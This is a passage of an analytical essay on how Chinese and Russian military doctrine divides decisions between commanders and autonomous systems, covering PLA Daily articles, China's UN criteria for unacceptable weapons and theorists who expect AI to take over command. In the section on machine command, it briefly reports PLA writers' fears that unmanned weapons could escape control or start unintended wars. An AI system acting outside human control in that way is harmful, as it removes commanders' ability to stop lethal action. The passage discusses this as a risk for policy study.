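# Human judgement and machine autonomy in the military doctrine of authoritarian states

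## Judgement, autonomy and where authoritarian doctrine is written

Every modern army divides the work of war between people and machines. Software sorts intelligence, plots routes, finds targets and, in some weapons, chooses what to hit after an operator has launched them. Military doctrine is an armed force's officially accepted views and rules on how it will fight. It sets out which of these tasks commanders may hand over to machines and which they must keep. Authoritarian rulers have an extra stake in this choice, because the officers who make decisions in war also have the means to overthrow them.

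China and Russia are the two authoritarian states whose doctrine outsiders can study best. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party and take their orders from the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Russia's forces answer to the president through the Ministry of Defence and the General Staff. Neither country has an election or a court that could realistically remove its leader. Both governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a strategic technology. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) cites China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI rules the world.

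Observers disagree about how authoritarian governments will use machine autonomy. China's official position is that the commander decides, but some Chinese theorists expect machines to take over command eventually. Some scholars think rulers will prefer machines to officers they distrust, while others think autocracies neglect the human skill that good machines require. All of these claims depend on what it means for a machine or a person to decide.

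### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using the information available to fill in what is missing, such as whether the shape under a camouflage net is a rocket launcher. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. For a soldier, that means deciding what is worth doing and at what risk, and then answering for it.

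Suppose a recognition system estimates a 90% probability that a vehicle is military. Whether to strike also depends on the good G that hitting a real military target would do and the harm H that hitting a civilian vehicle would do, neither of which any sensor measures. If p is the probability that the vehicle is military, a strike is worth pG − (1 − p)H on average. If holding fire has a value of zero, striking is right when p is greater than H/(H + G).

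If a mistake is 4 times as bad as a hit is good, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and the commander should strike. If a mistake is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%, and he should hold fire on the same evidence. A better sensor might raise the reading to 97% or lower it to 40%, which could change the decision but not the threshold. Someone has to choose the ratio, and the right one depends on the mission. If the vehicle may be a launcher about to fire on a city, a hit could be worth five times as much, which would reduce the ratio from 19 to 3.8 and the threshold from 95% to about 79%.

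Medicine has used rules of this kind for decades. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the first formal versions to papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline under which doctors consider a preventive drug once a patient's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%. A threshold that low makes sense if needless treatment does much less harm than a cancer the drug would have prevented.

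Their main concern is wrong predictions. Planners commonly act as if an estimate were accurate, and a threshold that works well with a sound model may work badly with a flawed one. If the recognition system confuses tractors with launchers, for example, its 90% readings might be right only 75% of the time in farming country. A strike based on a 90% reading would then be a mistake even under the lenient 80% threshold. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also has to judge how reliable the system's estimates are.

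Judgement can come before the moment of firing. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that where a commander can state in advance the exact conditions for an action, one act of judgement covers many cases, which strengthens the incentive to centralise decisions. Where cases vary too much for that, each prediction needs a fresh judgement from someone close to the event, and decisions spread downwards. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and aims are clear, as in logistics. In intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but aims are hard to weigh, they expect human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems each do part of one task. The dangerous combination is a clear aim with sparse data, because a weapon then pursues a fixed goal on bad information. They leave strategy and command, where data are poor and aims are disputed, to people. In a later article,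 *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that heavier reliance on AI makes the human element in war more important.

The border between prediction and judgement is less firm than they suggest when they treat AI as a way to make prediction easier. A system trained on thousands of past command decisions could perhaps predict which threshold a given commander would set. It would still matter whose decisions the system had learned from, and somebody would still have to be responsible for the strike.

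### The loop, and the systems outside it

Armies describe human control over a weapon by a person's place in a loop of finding a target, deciding, firing, and starting again. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. In the example above, an operator might read the 90% and press the button. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the operator might have ten seconds to stop a strike that has already begun. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the action, and the operator might have typed "95%" into the software days earlier and gone home. Autonomy is the degree to which a system, once started, carries out a task without further human input. A weapon can be highly autonomous in steering but have no autonomy in choosing targets. American policy classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous,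 with a human in the loop, because a person picked the target.

These are largely American terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international talks, so a Chinese or Russian promise of human control may not mean what a Western reader assumes. American policy does not require a person in the loop either. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. This wording may change. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered an update to the directive, and he asked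 how the department would limit the risks if the revision curtailed that judgement.

An article in War on the Rocks, an American online journal on defence, argues that the term "loop" should be dropped because it suggests a constant oversight that even ordinary weapons lack. It proposes the term "human judgement" instead, which a person exercises in authorising force before the weapon is launched. This is partly fair, since the operator who typed "95%" did make a judgement, but the loop terms describe whether anyone can still change that decision after launch.

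The American directive also leaves out autonomous systems that are not weapons. Decision-support systems, which sort information and propose options to a commander, can shape every strike in a campaign. A person formally makes each decision, but a tired officer who receives forty proposals an hour may approve them all because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Much Chinese and Russian writing on military AI concerns command, so this software matters at least as much as armed robots.

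### Command under a party or a ruler

When Chinese officials state that the commander decides, they mean a commander whose judgement is already shared and supervised, even without autonomous machines. In PLA units from the regiment or brigade upwards, a political commissar shares leadership with the military commander, and the unit's Party committee settles major questions collectively. Smaller units also have political officers, who look after loyalty, morale and discipline. In an emergency the leaders may act on the spot, but they must report to the committee afterwards and accept its review.

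The PLA took the commissar, and much of its early staff practice, from the Soviet Union. Soviet planning was highly centralised. Higher staffs used set norms to calculate how many guns, shells and hours an operation needed, and subordinates carried out the plan. Many Western armies profess the opposite principle, mission command, under which a superior gives an aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it. Planning by norms lends itself to automation because much of the work is already calculation. The two countries later diverged on political control. In 1942 the Soviet leadership replaced dual command with a single commander and a political deputy. Russia has kept single command, though it set up a new military-political directorate in 2018.

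Rulers who fear their own generals also practise coup-proofing, which means organising the army so that it cannot overthrow them. They promote loyal officers over able ones, build up a rival force beside the army, split commands, and discourage contact between units that might conspire. These measures often make the army fight less well, though researchers disagree about how much. It is also unclear what coup-proofing means for machine autonomy. Such rulers may like software because it does not plot, but a network that joins every sensor and gun in the country gives great power to the staff who run it.

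### Which texts count

No single book holds the doctrine of either country. Several kinds of text do, and they differ in how far they bind anyone.

| Text | Who issues it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Military strategic guidelines | Party leadership and Central Military Commission | Bind the whole PLA; full text not public |
| Operational regulations | Central Military Commission | Bind units in the field; unpublished |
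| Defence white papers | State Council Information Office | Official policy, partly for foreign readers |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | National Defence University (2020 edition) | Textbook for officers, close to doctrine but not an order |
| *PLA Daily* | Central Military Commission | Official newspaper; signed articles may be only opinion |
| **Russia** | | |
| Military Doctrine | Security Council drafts, president approves | Officially accepted views, at a high level |
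| Ministry concepts | Ministry of Defence | Guide planning in one field |
| Field regulations | Ministry of Defence | Bind commanders in battle; not all public |
| *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought") | Ministry of Defence | Theoretical journal with signed, often conflicting articles |

Outsiders cannot read China's most authoritative military texts. In November 2020, for example, the Central Military Commission issued a trial outline for joint operations, and state media announced it without publishing the text. Foreign scholars piece the strategic guidelines together from speeches, white papers and textbooks. They also rely heavily on *PLA Daily*, because it appears every day and prints long arguments about future war.

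Russia publishes its top military doctrine, but that document was never meant to settle who decides to use a weapon. The Russia Strategic Initiative's *Doctrine Primer* (2022), an American military guide, contrasts its high-level concepts with the volumes of detailed instruction in Western doctrine. The public versions of 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2014 deal with threats, alliances, mobilisation and the defence economy. The 2014 text lists computerised command at all levels among the equipment to be developed, but the list does not cover whether an officer may overrule the computer. The places to look for such a rule are the field regulations and the concept for military AI that the defence ministry adopted in 2022. China, by contrast, had published no strategy devoted to military AI when Puranen and Kukkola wrote.

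Journals give a livelier but less reliable picture. Puranen and Kukkola warn that Russian theoretical debate does not entirely match the ministry's own preparations. While theorists wrote about wars that information alone might win, the armed forces kept planning for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. The same caution applies to the Chinese press. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles, three quarters of them from *PLA Daily* and *China Defense News*, and noted that their ideas may not represent official policy.

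Such texts can show what an institution authorises, which words it allows and which questions it leaves open, but not whether the author believes what he writes or whether any brigade acts on it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey covers texts from 18 October 2017, when Xi told the Party congress that the PLA should speed up "military intelligentization". Praise for the idea after that date is weak evidence that a writer believes in it. Disagreement is better evidence of what writers think, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found enough of it to conclude that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of what intelligent warfare is.

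### Mechanised, informatised, intelligentised

Xi's phrase belongs to a sequence of "forms" of war that appears in nearly all Chinese writing on the subject. The sequence begins with cold weapons, followed by firearms and then mechanised war with engines and armour. The present form is informatised warfare, which relies on sensors, networks and precision weapons and aims to paralyse the enemy's whole system by striking its command posts, radars and data links. The next is intelligentised warfare, built on artificial intelligence and unmanned systems. Chinese theorists associate each form with its own kind of supremacy. In mechanised war it is supremacy in firepower and manoeuvre, and in informatised war it is supremacy in information. In intelligentised war it is a "supremacy of intelligence", which they link to better algorithms, better data and interference with the enemy's thinking.

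The PLA uses this scheme in its planning. Its planners first identify the prevailing form of war and the main strategic direction, then base the strategic guidelines on both. As Puranen and Kukkola describe them, the current guidelines still name informatised warfare as the form, and Taiwan and the South China Sea as the direction. The white papers of 2015 and 2019 announce a shift towards intelligentised war, but official sources place it in its earliest phase and give no date for its full arrival. The scheme is Marxist in origin, and Chinese theorists regard the change as the product of material conditions to which an army must adapt. A PLA officer can therefore argue in print about how soon machines will matter and how much they should do, but can hardly question whether the change is coming. Russian theorists, who speak of the changing "character of war", have no comparable official sequence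 and argue more openly about what the next war will look like.

Material on China and Russia is plentiful. Puranen and Kukkola drew on Chinese and Russian publications from January 2014 to October 2024, and the war in Ukraine has added evidence of what Russia does in practice. The evidence on Iran and North Korea is thin. Outsiders have no comparable run of military journals and work mostly from state media, parades, wreckage and the assessments of hostile governments. Generalisations about authoritarian doctrine therefore rest largely on evidence from two armies that inherited Marxist theory and Soviet institutions, and a trait found in both may come from that inheritance more than from authoritarian rule.

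## The official Chinese position: the commander decides

After Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentisation, its theorists had to explain what officers would still do. Chinese military newspapers have printed the same answer ever since, that machines may gather information, calculate, propose options and carry out orders, but a human commander makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

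### The position in the military press

PLA Daily published a short version of this position on 31 December 2024. *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star took from the South China Morning Post, gives the reasoning in English. According to this argument, AI has no self-awareness, so it cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them, whereas a commander can rethink a plan as circumstances change. AI also works within boundaries fixed by its algorithms, and its responses often lack originality, while people can improvise and exploit an enemy's weakness. AI should therefore help with data analysis, simulation and planning, in a division of labour where "humans plan and AI executes" under some human oversight.

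The same article also favours having machines analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final choice. A machine that carries out a decision may execute a sound plan badly, but one that suggests actions beforehand can shape the plan itself without anyone noticing. An officer may closely supervise how machines carry out orders and still have very little control over how their suggestions influence the plan.

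As evidence, the article cites missile defence, where human operators typically make the final decision even over advanced autonomous systems. This is only partly true. Many warships carry close-in guns with an automatic mode. The crew decides to switch this mode on before any missiles appear, and the gun then picks out and fires at incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot.

Another much-cited text, Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in People's Navy, the PLA Navy's official newspaper, in a series meant to help sailors understand intelligent warfare. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College translated it. Zhang warns against both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do anything. Zhang argues that AI can disrupt the form of war but cannot change its essence, which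 remains politics by means of bloodshed, and that the officers, soldiers and ordinary people who take part still determine the outcome.

That "cannot" protects the commander's role much less than it seems to, because it concerns the nature of war and leaves open who approves a strike. In the same passage Zhang predicts flat command networks, swarms of unmanned weapons, and weapon systems with a weak centre or none at all, and expects them to completely change the human-centred model of control and decision. An officer could accept every limit on Zhang's list and still let a swarm choose its own targets. A companion article in the series goes further. According to Christopher Sharman, the institute's director, it presents unmanned systems as more flexible because they remove the need for command and control.

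Most Chinese writers reconcile the two ideas by separating levels of command. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that the majority in their survey kept people in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but left them only limited control over machines at the tactical level. These writers often drew on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. They pointed out that people design, build and manage even the most advanced weapons, and that war is still an attempt to influence a human enemy. A minority expected machines to take a larger role eventually.

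By 2026 PLA Daily's contributors on command largely took the need for machines for granted. PLA Daily's *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* (2026), published in July, calls for a leap in "intelligentised" command and control, arguing that a more complicated battlefield requires it. PLA Daily's *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026), published in October, argues for "flexible command". It recommends tougher headquarters, more adaptable groupings of units, quicker staff procedures and "dynamic authorisation", which suggests permissions that widen or narrow as a battle develops. All of this must rest on centralised and unified command, so authority may move down the chain for a time but still belongs to the top.

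The November contribution, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), argues that AI has widened what commanders can perceive, sped up calculation and made action more precise, so the battlefield looks more transparent. Uncertainty nevertheless remains in every link of the chain of command, in a form that is harder to see. This is a better reason for keeping a commander than the claim that machines lack originality. A recognition system can report 90% confidence while being right only 75% of the time, without the hesitation that would reveal a scout's doubt over the radio.

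### Why a machine may not command

Chinese writers rely most on an argument about responsibility. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, cites a 2025 PLA Daily article which holds that AI cannot settle who has authority and who is accountable, since only a person can run the risks of war and answer for them. The reasoning is roughly that an order to fight leads to deaths, so somebody has to answer for it, and nobody can punish, demote or shame software. On this view, authority should rest with whoever answers for its use, so it must rest with a person.

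This argument is more durable than the others because it does not depend on how good the machine is. Even a model that planned better than every general in the PLA could not stand trial. But the argument shows only that someone must be answerable, not that this person must make each choice. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happened while he was asleep, and an army could likewise hold a commander responsible for strikes that software selected. Chinese writers tend to treat authority and responsibility as one thing, but a military that adopted machine command could separate them by issuing its orders in a human commander's name.

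This position is also not specifically authoritarian. EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026) quotes Major General John Cogbill of the US Army as saying, at an American conference on land warfare in the Pacific, that AI cannot replace "the command responsibility, the risk acceptance". The difference is in who holds the commander to account afterwards. An American general may have to explain himself to a court martial, Congress and the press, while a PLA commander answers to his unit's Party committee and, above it, to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

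A second argument is that fixed routines are dangerous in war because an enemy can learn them and prepare. A system that has learned from past battles may repeat their tactics, while a commander can do something that no record would have predicted. This argument was strong against software that followed hand-written rules, but it is weaker against systems that learn, and could get weaker still as models improve. People also have habits, and a staff that plans by set norms is easy to predict. A machine can at least vary its choices at random, which officers find hard to do. The argument therefore favours whichever is harder for the enemy to predict, and that could change.

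The third reason for leaving the final decision to the commander is opacity. According to the December 2024 article, this protects against errors that come from the "black-box" nature of AI, meaning that nobody can fully trace how a model reached its answer. But the commander can't fully trace it either. He can catch the model's mistakes if he has other information, such as a drone picture or a report from a unit nearby. If he has only the model's recommendation, his approval does not check it. Opacity is therefore a good reason to give commanders independent sources and time to use them, since their approval alone offers little protection.

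### How often PLA Daily repeats it

A few articles can show what the PLA permits, but not how much weight it gives to the idea that the commander decides. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, tried to measure that weight. He collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He searched the full text of each article for Chinese terms and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, in language such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Neither people nor an automated classifier sorted the articles, so the method measures how often the newspaper uses certain wording.

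| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentisation or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The emphasis has therefore grown somewhat faster than AI coverage as a whole. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, about 117 such articles would have appeared in 2025 instead of 153. The rise is modest, though, and the 2018 count was small. Ten more such articles that year would have raised the share to 5.7% and removed most of the difference.

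AI coverage is also an imprecise basis for comparison, because it includes articles on drone repair or training simulators that never mention command. It is better to compare with articles that link AI to command, which Lim reports roughly tripled, so a 3.4-fold increase is about the same growth. PLA Daily's contributors have plainly not stopped mentioning the commander as their enthusiasm for AI increased, but the figures do not show that they have become much more insistent about him. Lim concludes that the newspaper returns to this reassurance whenever it discusses AI and command. That claim is stronger than a keyword count can support, since he does not say how many such articles omit the reassurance.

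Keyword searches may also miscount articles. A writer can use the phrase "human in the loop" while predicting the end of human control, by saying that informatised war had a human in the loop but the next kind of war will have data there instead. Lim counts only articles that explicitly place authority with a person, which should exclude some of these cases, but excluding all of them would require someone to read the articles. The error might be similar in both years, in which case the trend would still hold.

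Lim also compared the terms contributors use to defend the commander's role. Operational terms, such as the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command, outnumber terms for Party leadership and political control by well over 20 to one. This is partly because the argument concerns who can bear responsibility in battle, and probably partly because almost any article about fighting mentions commanders and battlefields. In addition, the Party's authority over the PLA is settled, so an officer writing on targeting software has no need to defend it.

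Lim warns against reading the ratio as proof that the motive is professional rather than political, because professional responsibility and Party control overlap in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's final say also defends the standing of the officer corps, whether the threat comes from an algorithm or a political superior. Operational wording can also serve political purposes. The October article on flexible command uses the phrase "centralised and unified", which sounds like a description of a headquarters but is also how the Party describes the leadership of its Central Committee. A keyword search could count the phrase as either professional or political.

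Lim takes the counts as evidence of institutional commitment. The PLA has authorised this message for more than seven years without revising it, even though Xi has removed most of his senior commanders in that time.

### What China says abroad

Chinese officials present the same principle to foreigners, often as a criticism of the United States. On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US government wanted unrestricted military use of American companies' AI. In a reply the ministry published as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Jiang condemned letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said people must keep the leading role in military AI.

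The ministry issued the reply in Chinese and English. Only the English version, meant for foreign readers, says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version calls only for human primacy (由人主导), a leading role that could describe a commander who sets the aim and leaves the rest to machines. A translator may have added the firmer promise from older diplomatic language. Neither version defines "relevant" or "excessively".

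China's most exact wording is in its proposals to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2018 Chinese diplomats said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind.

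| Characteristic | Meaning | A weapon lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough charge or other means to kill | It only jams or observes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A person confirms any step |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | It has a working recall signal |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | It looks for one type of target |
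| Evolution | It learns in use and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Its software stays fixed after launch |

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies. A drone that flies into a 20-kilometre square, recognises air-defence radars and destroys them without human approval is lethal and autonomous. But it targets only radars, runs fixed software and accepts a recall signal, so it falls outside the definition. Few armies would want a weapon that did meet all five criteria, since it could attack their own troops and they could not switch it off. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

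The working paper describes its list as "not limited to" these characteristics, so a Chinese diplomat could argue that the definition could be broadened. A narrow ban that spared missile defences and existing homing weapons would also be easier for large military powers to accept than a broad one. But the paper would allow highly autonomous weapons as long as they comply with the law of war and stay under human control, which includes a person's ability to suspend them at any time. This amounts to having a human on the loop. The domestic phrase "the commander decides" suggests that somebody makes a choice, whereas under China's UN position it is enough that somebody could interrupt the weapon. China continues to support a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", and it abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2025.

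China has taken a clearer position on nuclear weapons. The Star reports that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed at a meeting in Peru in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should make decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a non-binding document on responsible military AI that about 60 governments supported.

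The nuclear statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps leading up to it. American policy in 2022 went further, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the Peru statement's wording, software could classify a radar track as an incoming missile, estimate its target and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. This matters more if the person has only minutes to decide. According to American assessments, China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. The statement also has no means of verification, and neither government could inspect the other's command software to check compliance.

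### When the commander only approves

Most combat decisions are not nuclear, and for these the official position has to fit ordinary staff routine. PLA officers call the central act of command "settling the resolve" (定下决心). *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model for command and control and includes some of its sample answers. One answer lists the steps in settling the resolve. The commander first analyses the enemy's tactics, forces, equipment and terrain, then assesses the situation, including the threat on each side and the importance of the objectives, and then draws up plans.

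A model that can describe these steps cannot necessarily carry them out, but the list helps to show what would be left for the commander if software did. The first step is mostly prediction. The second mixes prediction with judgement, because it includes the importance of an objective, which is G in the earlier strike calculation, the good that a hit would do. If software assigns that value before it ranks the options, it has already made part of the decision that officially belongs to the commander. He sees three ranked plans, but the ranking depends on weights that came from a programmer or from training data.

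Chinese developers are at least testing tools of this type. *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров*, a Russian news item by Агеев, reports that China's National University of Defense Technology has built a "digital chief of staff" and tested it in simulated amphibious landings against five officers with 12 years' service. The system reportedly reached decisions 43% faster, remained more than 90% accurate under jamming, and is already entering battalion headquarters. This is a second-hand account of a very small trial, and it is inconsistent about what the system did. According to the headline, the AI outperformed real commanders, but according to a later passage, it helped human commanders act 43% faster than before. Those are very different results under the official position that the commander decides.

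More importantly, the system identifies the "critical information requirements", the facts the mission's success depends on. In American practice the commander chooses these himself, so that his staff know what he thinks matters. If a machine chooses them, its choice also determines what information reaches him, and he may approve a plan without learning a fact that would have made him reject it.

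The formal rule that the commander decides guarantees little about the quality of his decisions. Suppose a system sends an officer forty strike proposals an hour, which gives him 90 seconds for each, and one in ten is wrong. An officer with his own sources who catches 80% of the errors lets through fewer than one bad strike an hour, while a tired officer who catches 10% lets through nearly four. Both have formally decided on all forty proposals. Officers may also have an incentive to accept the system's advice. An officer who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong has to explain to a Party committee why he ignored advice that is on record. One who accepted the same advice can blame the machine, even if he was responsible under the doctrine.

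The rule has some effect. It excludes command software that issues orders while nobody is on duty, and it gives a cautious officer official wording to cite when he refuses a recommendation. Knowing in advance that he will take the blame could also make him check more carefully. A commander can use his judgement beforehand by setting limits on what the system may do. PLA Daily's articles on autonomy allow for this, since in Lim's account commanders delegate bounded autonomy and keep the authority to intervene.

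Whether "the commander decides" limits machine autonomy therefore depends on details that the slogan omits, such as who sets the weights and thresholds, how long an officer has to decide, what he can see apart from the machine's advice, and what happens to him if he rejects it. The American directive on autonomous weapons is also vague about judgement, but it requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. China has published no comparable procedure, though the PLA may have one in regulations that outsiders cannot read.

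## Chinese theorists who expect machines to take over command

A second group of Chinese military theorists predicts that machines will take over command. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that these theorists are a minority. They rarely contradict the official position openly, and most accept that humans make the decisions now but argue that this will eventually stop working.

Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng set out the clearest timetable in a 2021 book on unmanned warfare, which Puranen and Kukkola summarise. Hu and Sun think intelligentised war is now in a "germinating" phase, in which AI handles routine tasks such as intelligence analysis, and that this will peak by about 2030. In a "developed" phase around the 2050s, they expect autonomous drones and small swarms to fight increasingly outside the loop of their human commanders. In a "mature" phase, which they place in the distant future without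 a date, they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to run whole formations and decide by itself how to design and conduct operations.

Machines take over judgement only in the mature phase, when an AGI designs the operation and so also decides what is worth attacking and what losses to accept. In the 2050s phase, people might not approve each strike, but a person could still choose the aim, the area and the types of target.

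### Why they expect the change

Chinese theorists start from the problem that satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals produce more data than any staff can read, and they see machine learning as the remedy. If software picks out what matters, it is easy to argue that it should also choose the response, because the opportunity to act may be brief. For example, a rocket launcher might need five minutes to stop, fire and drive away. If a drone takes one minute to find it and a missile takes two minutes to arrive, an officer has two minutes to approve the strike. If the enemy trains its crews to leave within three minutes, he has no time, and the army must either delegate the decision in advance or let the launcher go.

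The pressure to hand command to machines grows when both sides automate. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng argued in PLA Daily on 12 November 2026 that unmanned swarms are too unpredictable for a force that relies on advance plans, and that the answer to AI is better AI. On this reasoning, an army may have to adopt machine command against its wishes if an enemy does so first. An article in PLA Daily on 24 October opens with a remark by Friedrich Engels that technical advances force changes in how armies fight, often against the will of their commanders. For officers trained in Marxism, quoting Engels is a respectable way to suggest that their preference for human command may not matter much.

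Chinese writers also expect autonomous weapons to be cheaper than manned ones, because they need no pressurised cockpit and a military can copy software instead of training another pilot. Some writers add a humanitarian argument. Puranen and Kukkola report that Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University expects great powers to fight limited wars mainly with robots, at sea or in deserts, where few people would die. But Pang also expects cheaper wars to start more easily, so total deaths could rise even if each war were less deadly.

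The argument from speed is much stronger for some decisions than for others. Taking ten minutes to think would mean losing the launcher, but would add only about 1% to a staff's twelve-hour planning cycle. Speed is therefore a good reason to expect drones to operate without a human in the loop, but it gives little reason to expect an AGI to command a formation. To support that prediction, the theorists also have to show that machines will plan better than people.

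### Machine command in PLA Daily

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force surveyed all the articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in total. Of these, 132 (36%) refer to intelligentisation. Military decision-making was the most common of the four main uses he identified, with 40 articles, ahead of unmanned weapons with 27.

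The 40 articles concern decision-making in general, so their number does not show how many writers want machines to decide. Many of the writers expect AI to make commanders faster, and some state that current AI cannot completely replace people. But some describe AI's role growing in stages. At first, a commander preparing for battle asks a language model about similar past wars. Later, the model turns the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the end, AI takes part in everything from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions.

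These writers thought AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders because it had outscored more than 90% of candidates in the US bar exam and 99% in a biology olympiad. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so the scores no longer matter much, but the inference is still weak. An exam question has a known answer and contains everything a candidate needs. A commander deciding whether to give up a bridge may not know what is on the other side, and his superiors may disagree afterwards about whether he was right.

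Sheng, Liang and Song also describe three stages. Theirs end with a self-evolving combat system, but people keep a role in it.

| Stage | Hu and Sun (2021) | Writers in Takagi's survey (2023) | Sheng, Liang and Song in PLA Daily (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | AI does routine tasks, until about 2030 | AI improves human decisions | AI makes parts of the existing system more efficient |
| Middle | Drones and small swarms fight increasingly outside the loop, around the 2050s | AI drafts whole operational plans from a commander's guidance | Flatter organisation and partial autonomy |
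| Late | AGI commands formations, no date | AI dominates battlefield decisions | The system perceives, decides and evolves by itself, while people set rules and supervise |

The 2023 articles also list many dangers. Unmanned weapons might escape control, misread a situation because of biased training data, or start a war nobody intended. Fighting could move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis escalates before they can stop it. Contributors point out that reconnaissance produces mostly unlabelled data, which standard machine learning cannot easily use, and that an enemy will deliberately mix in false data. Some think that learning fast enough to keep up with a battle would require quantum computers. Others conclude that humans will rule the battlefield until a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

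Many of these writers remain optimistic because they expect AI to create a new kind of war in which today's problems may no longer matter. One of them compares the situation to London in the early twentieth century, when manure from 300,000 horses covered the streets until cars replaced the horses. The comparison is misleading because AI would not replace the enemy, who would have even more reason to feed false data to an army that depended on AI.

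Takagi concludes that the PLA is betting on the technology despite knowing the risks. He compares overconfidence in AI with the theory of the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet, who claimed in the 1920s that bombing alone could break an enemy's will. But he points out that Germany developed its ideas about armoured warfare in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive. The present state of a technology therefore does not show whether an early theory about it is badly wrong or well ahead of its rivals.

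### Hybrid intelligence, step by step

Chinese writers use the term "hybrid intelligence" (混合智能) for a person and an AI that form a single decision-making unit, an arrangement between a commander who decides everything and an AI that commands a division. Iida (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found that Chinese writers expected such joint decisions to become the norm and people to withdraw from the front to set strategy and direct campaigns. Russian writers, by contrast, usually give AI a supporting role in command and seldom endorse such a merger.

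In a 2023 PLA Daily article that Puranen and Kukkola cite, Nie describes a command aid for which the commander only has to define broad objectives. The system offers several plans, and he chooses one and develops it. Contributors in Takagi's survey also propose software that estimates each plan's chance of success and suggests changes during the battle. The following example combines these proposals, using invented numbers.

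A battalion commander has to capture a small harbour. He first gives the system his aim of taking it by 06:00 with the cranes intact and no more than 40 casualties. Choosing this aim is purely a matter of judgement, and the software cannot do it for him.

The software then fuses 3,000 images, radar tracks and unit reports into a map of 60 enemy positions, each with a probability. The commander can check two or three against the original pictures but has to trust the rest.

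Next the software generates options, perhaps drafting 500 plans and discarding all but two. The commander never sees the other 498, and at this stage he can no longer follow the reasoning. For example, a plan that begins by offering the garrison terms of surrender will not reach him if nobody gave the software a way to score such an offer.

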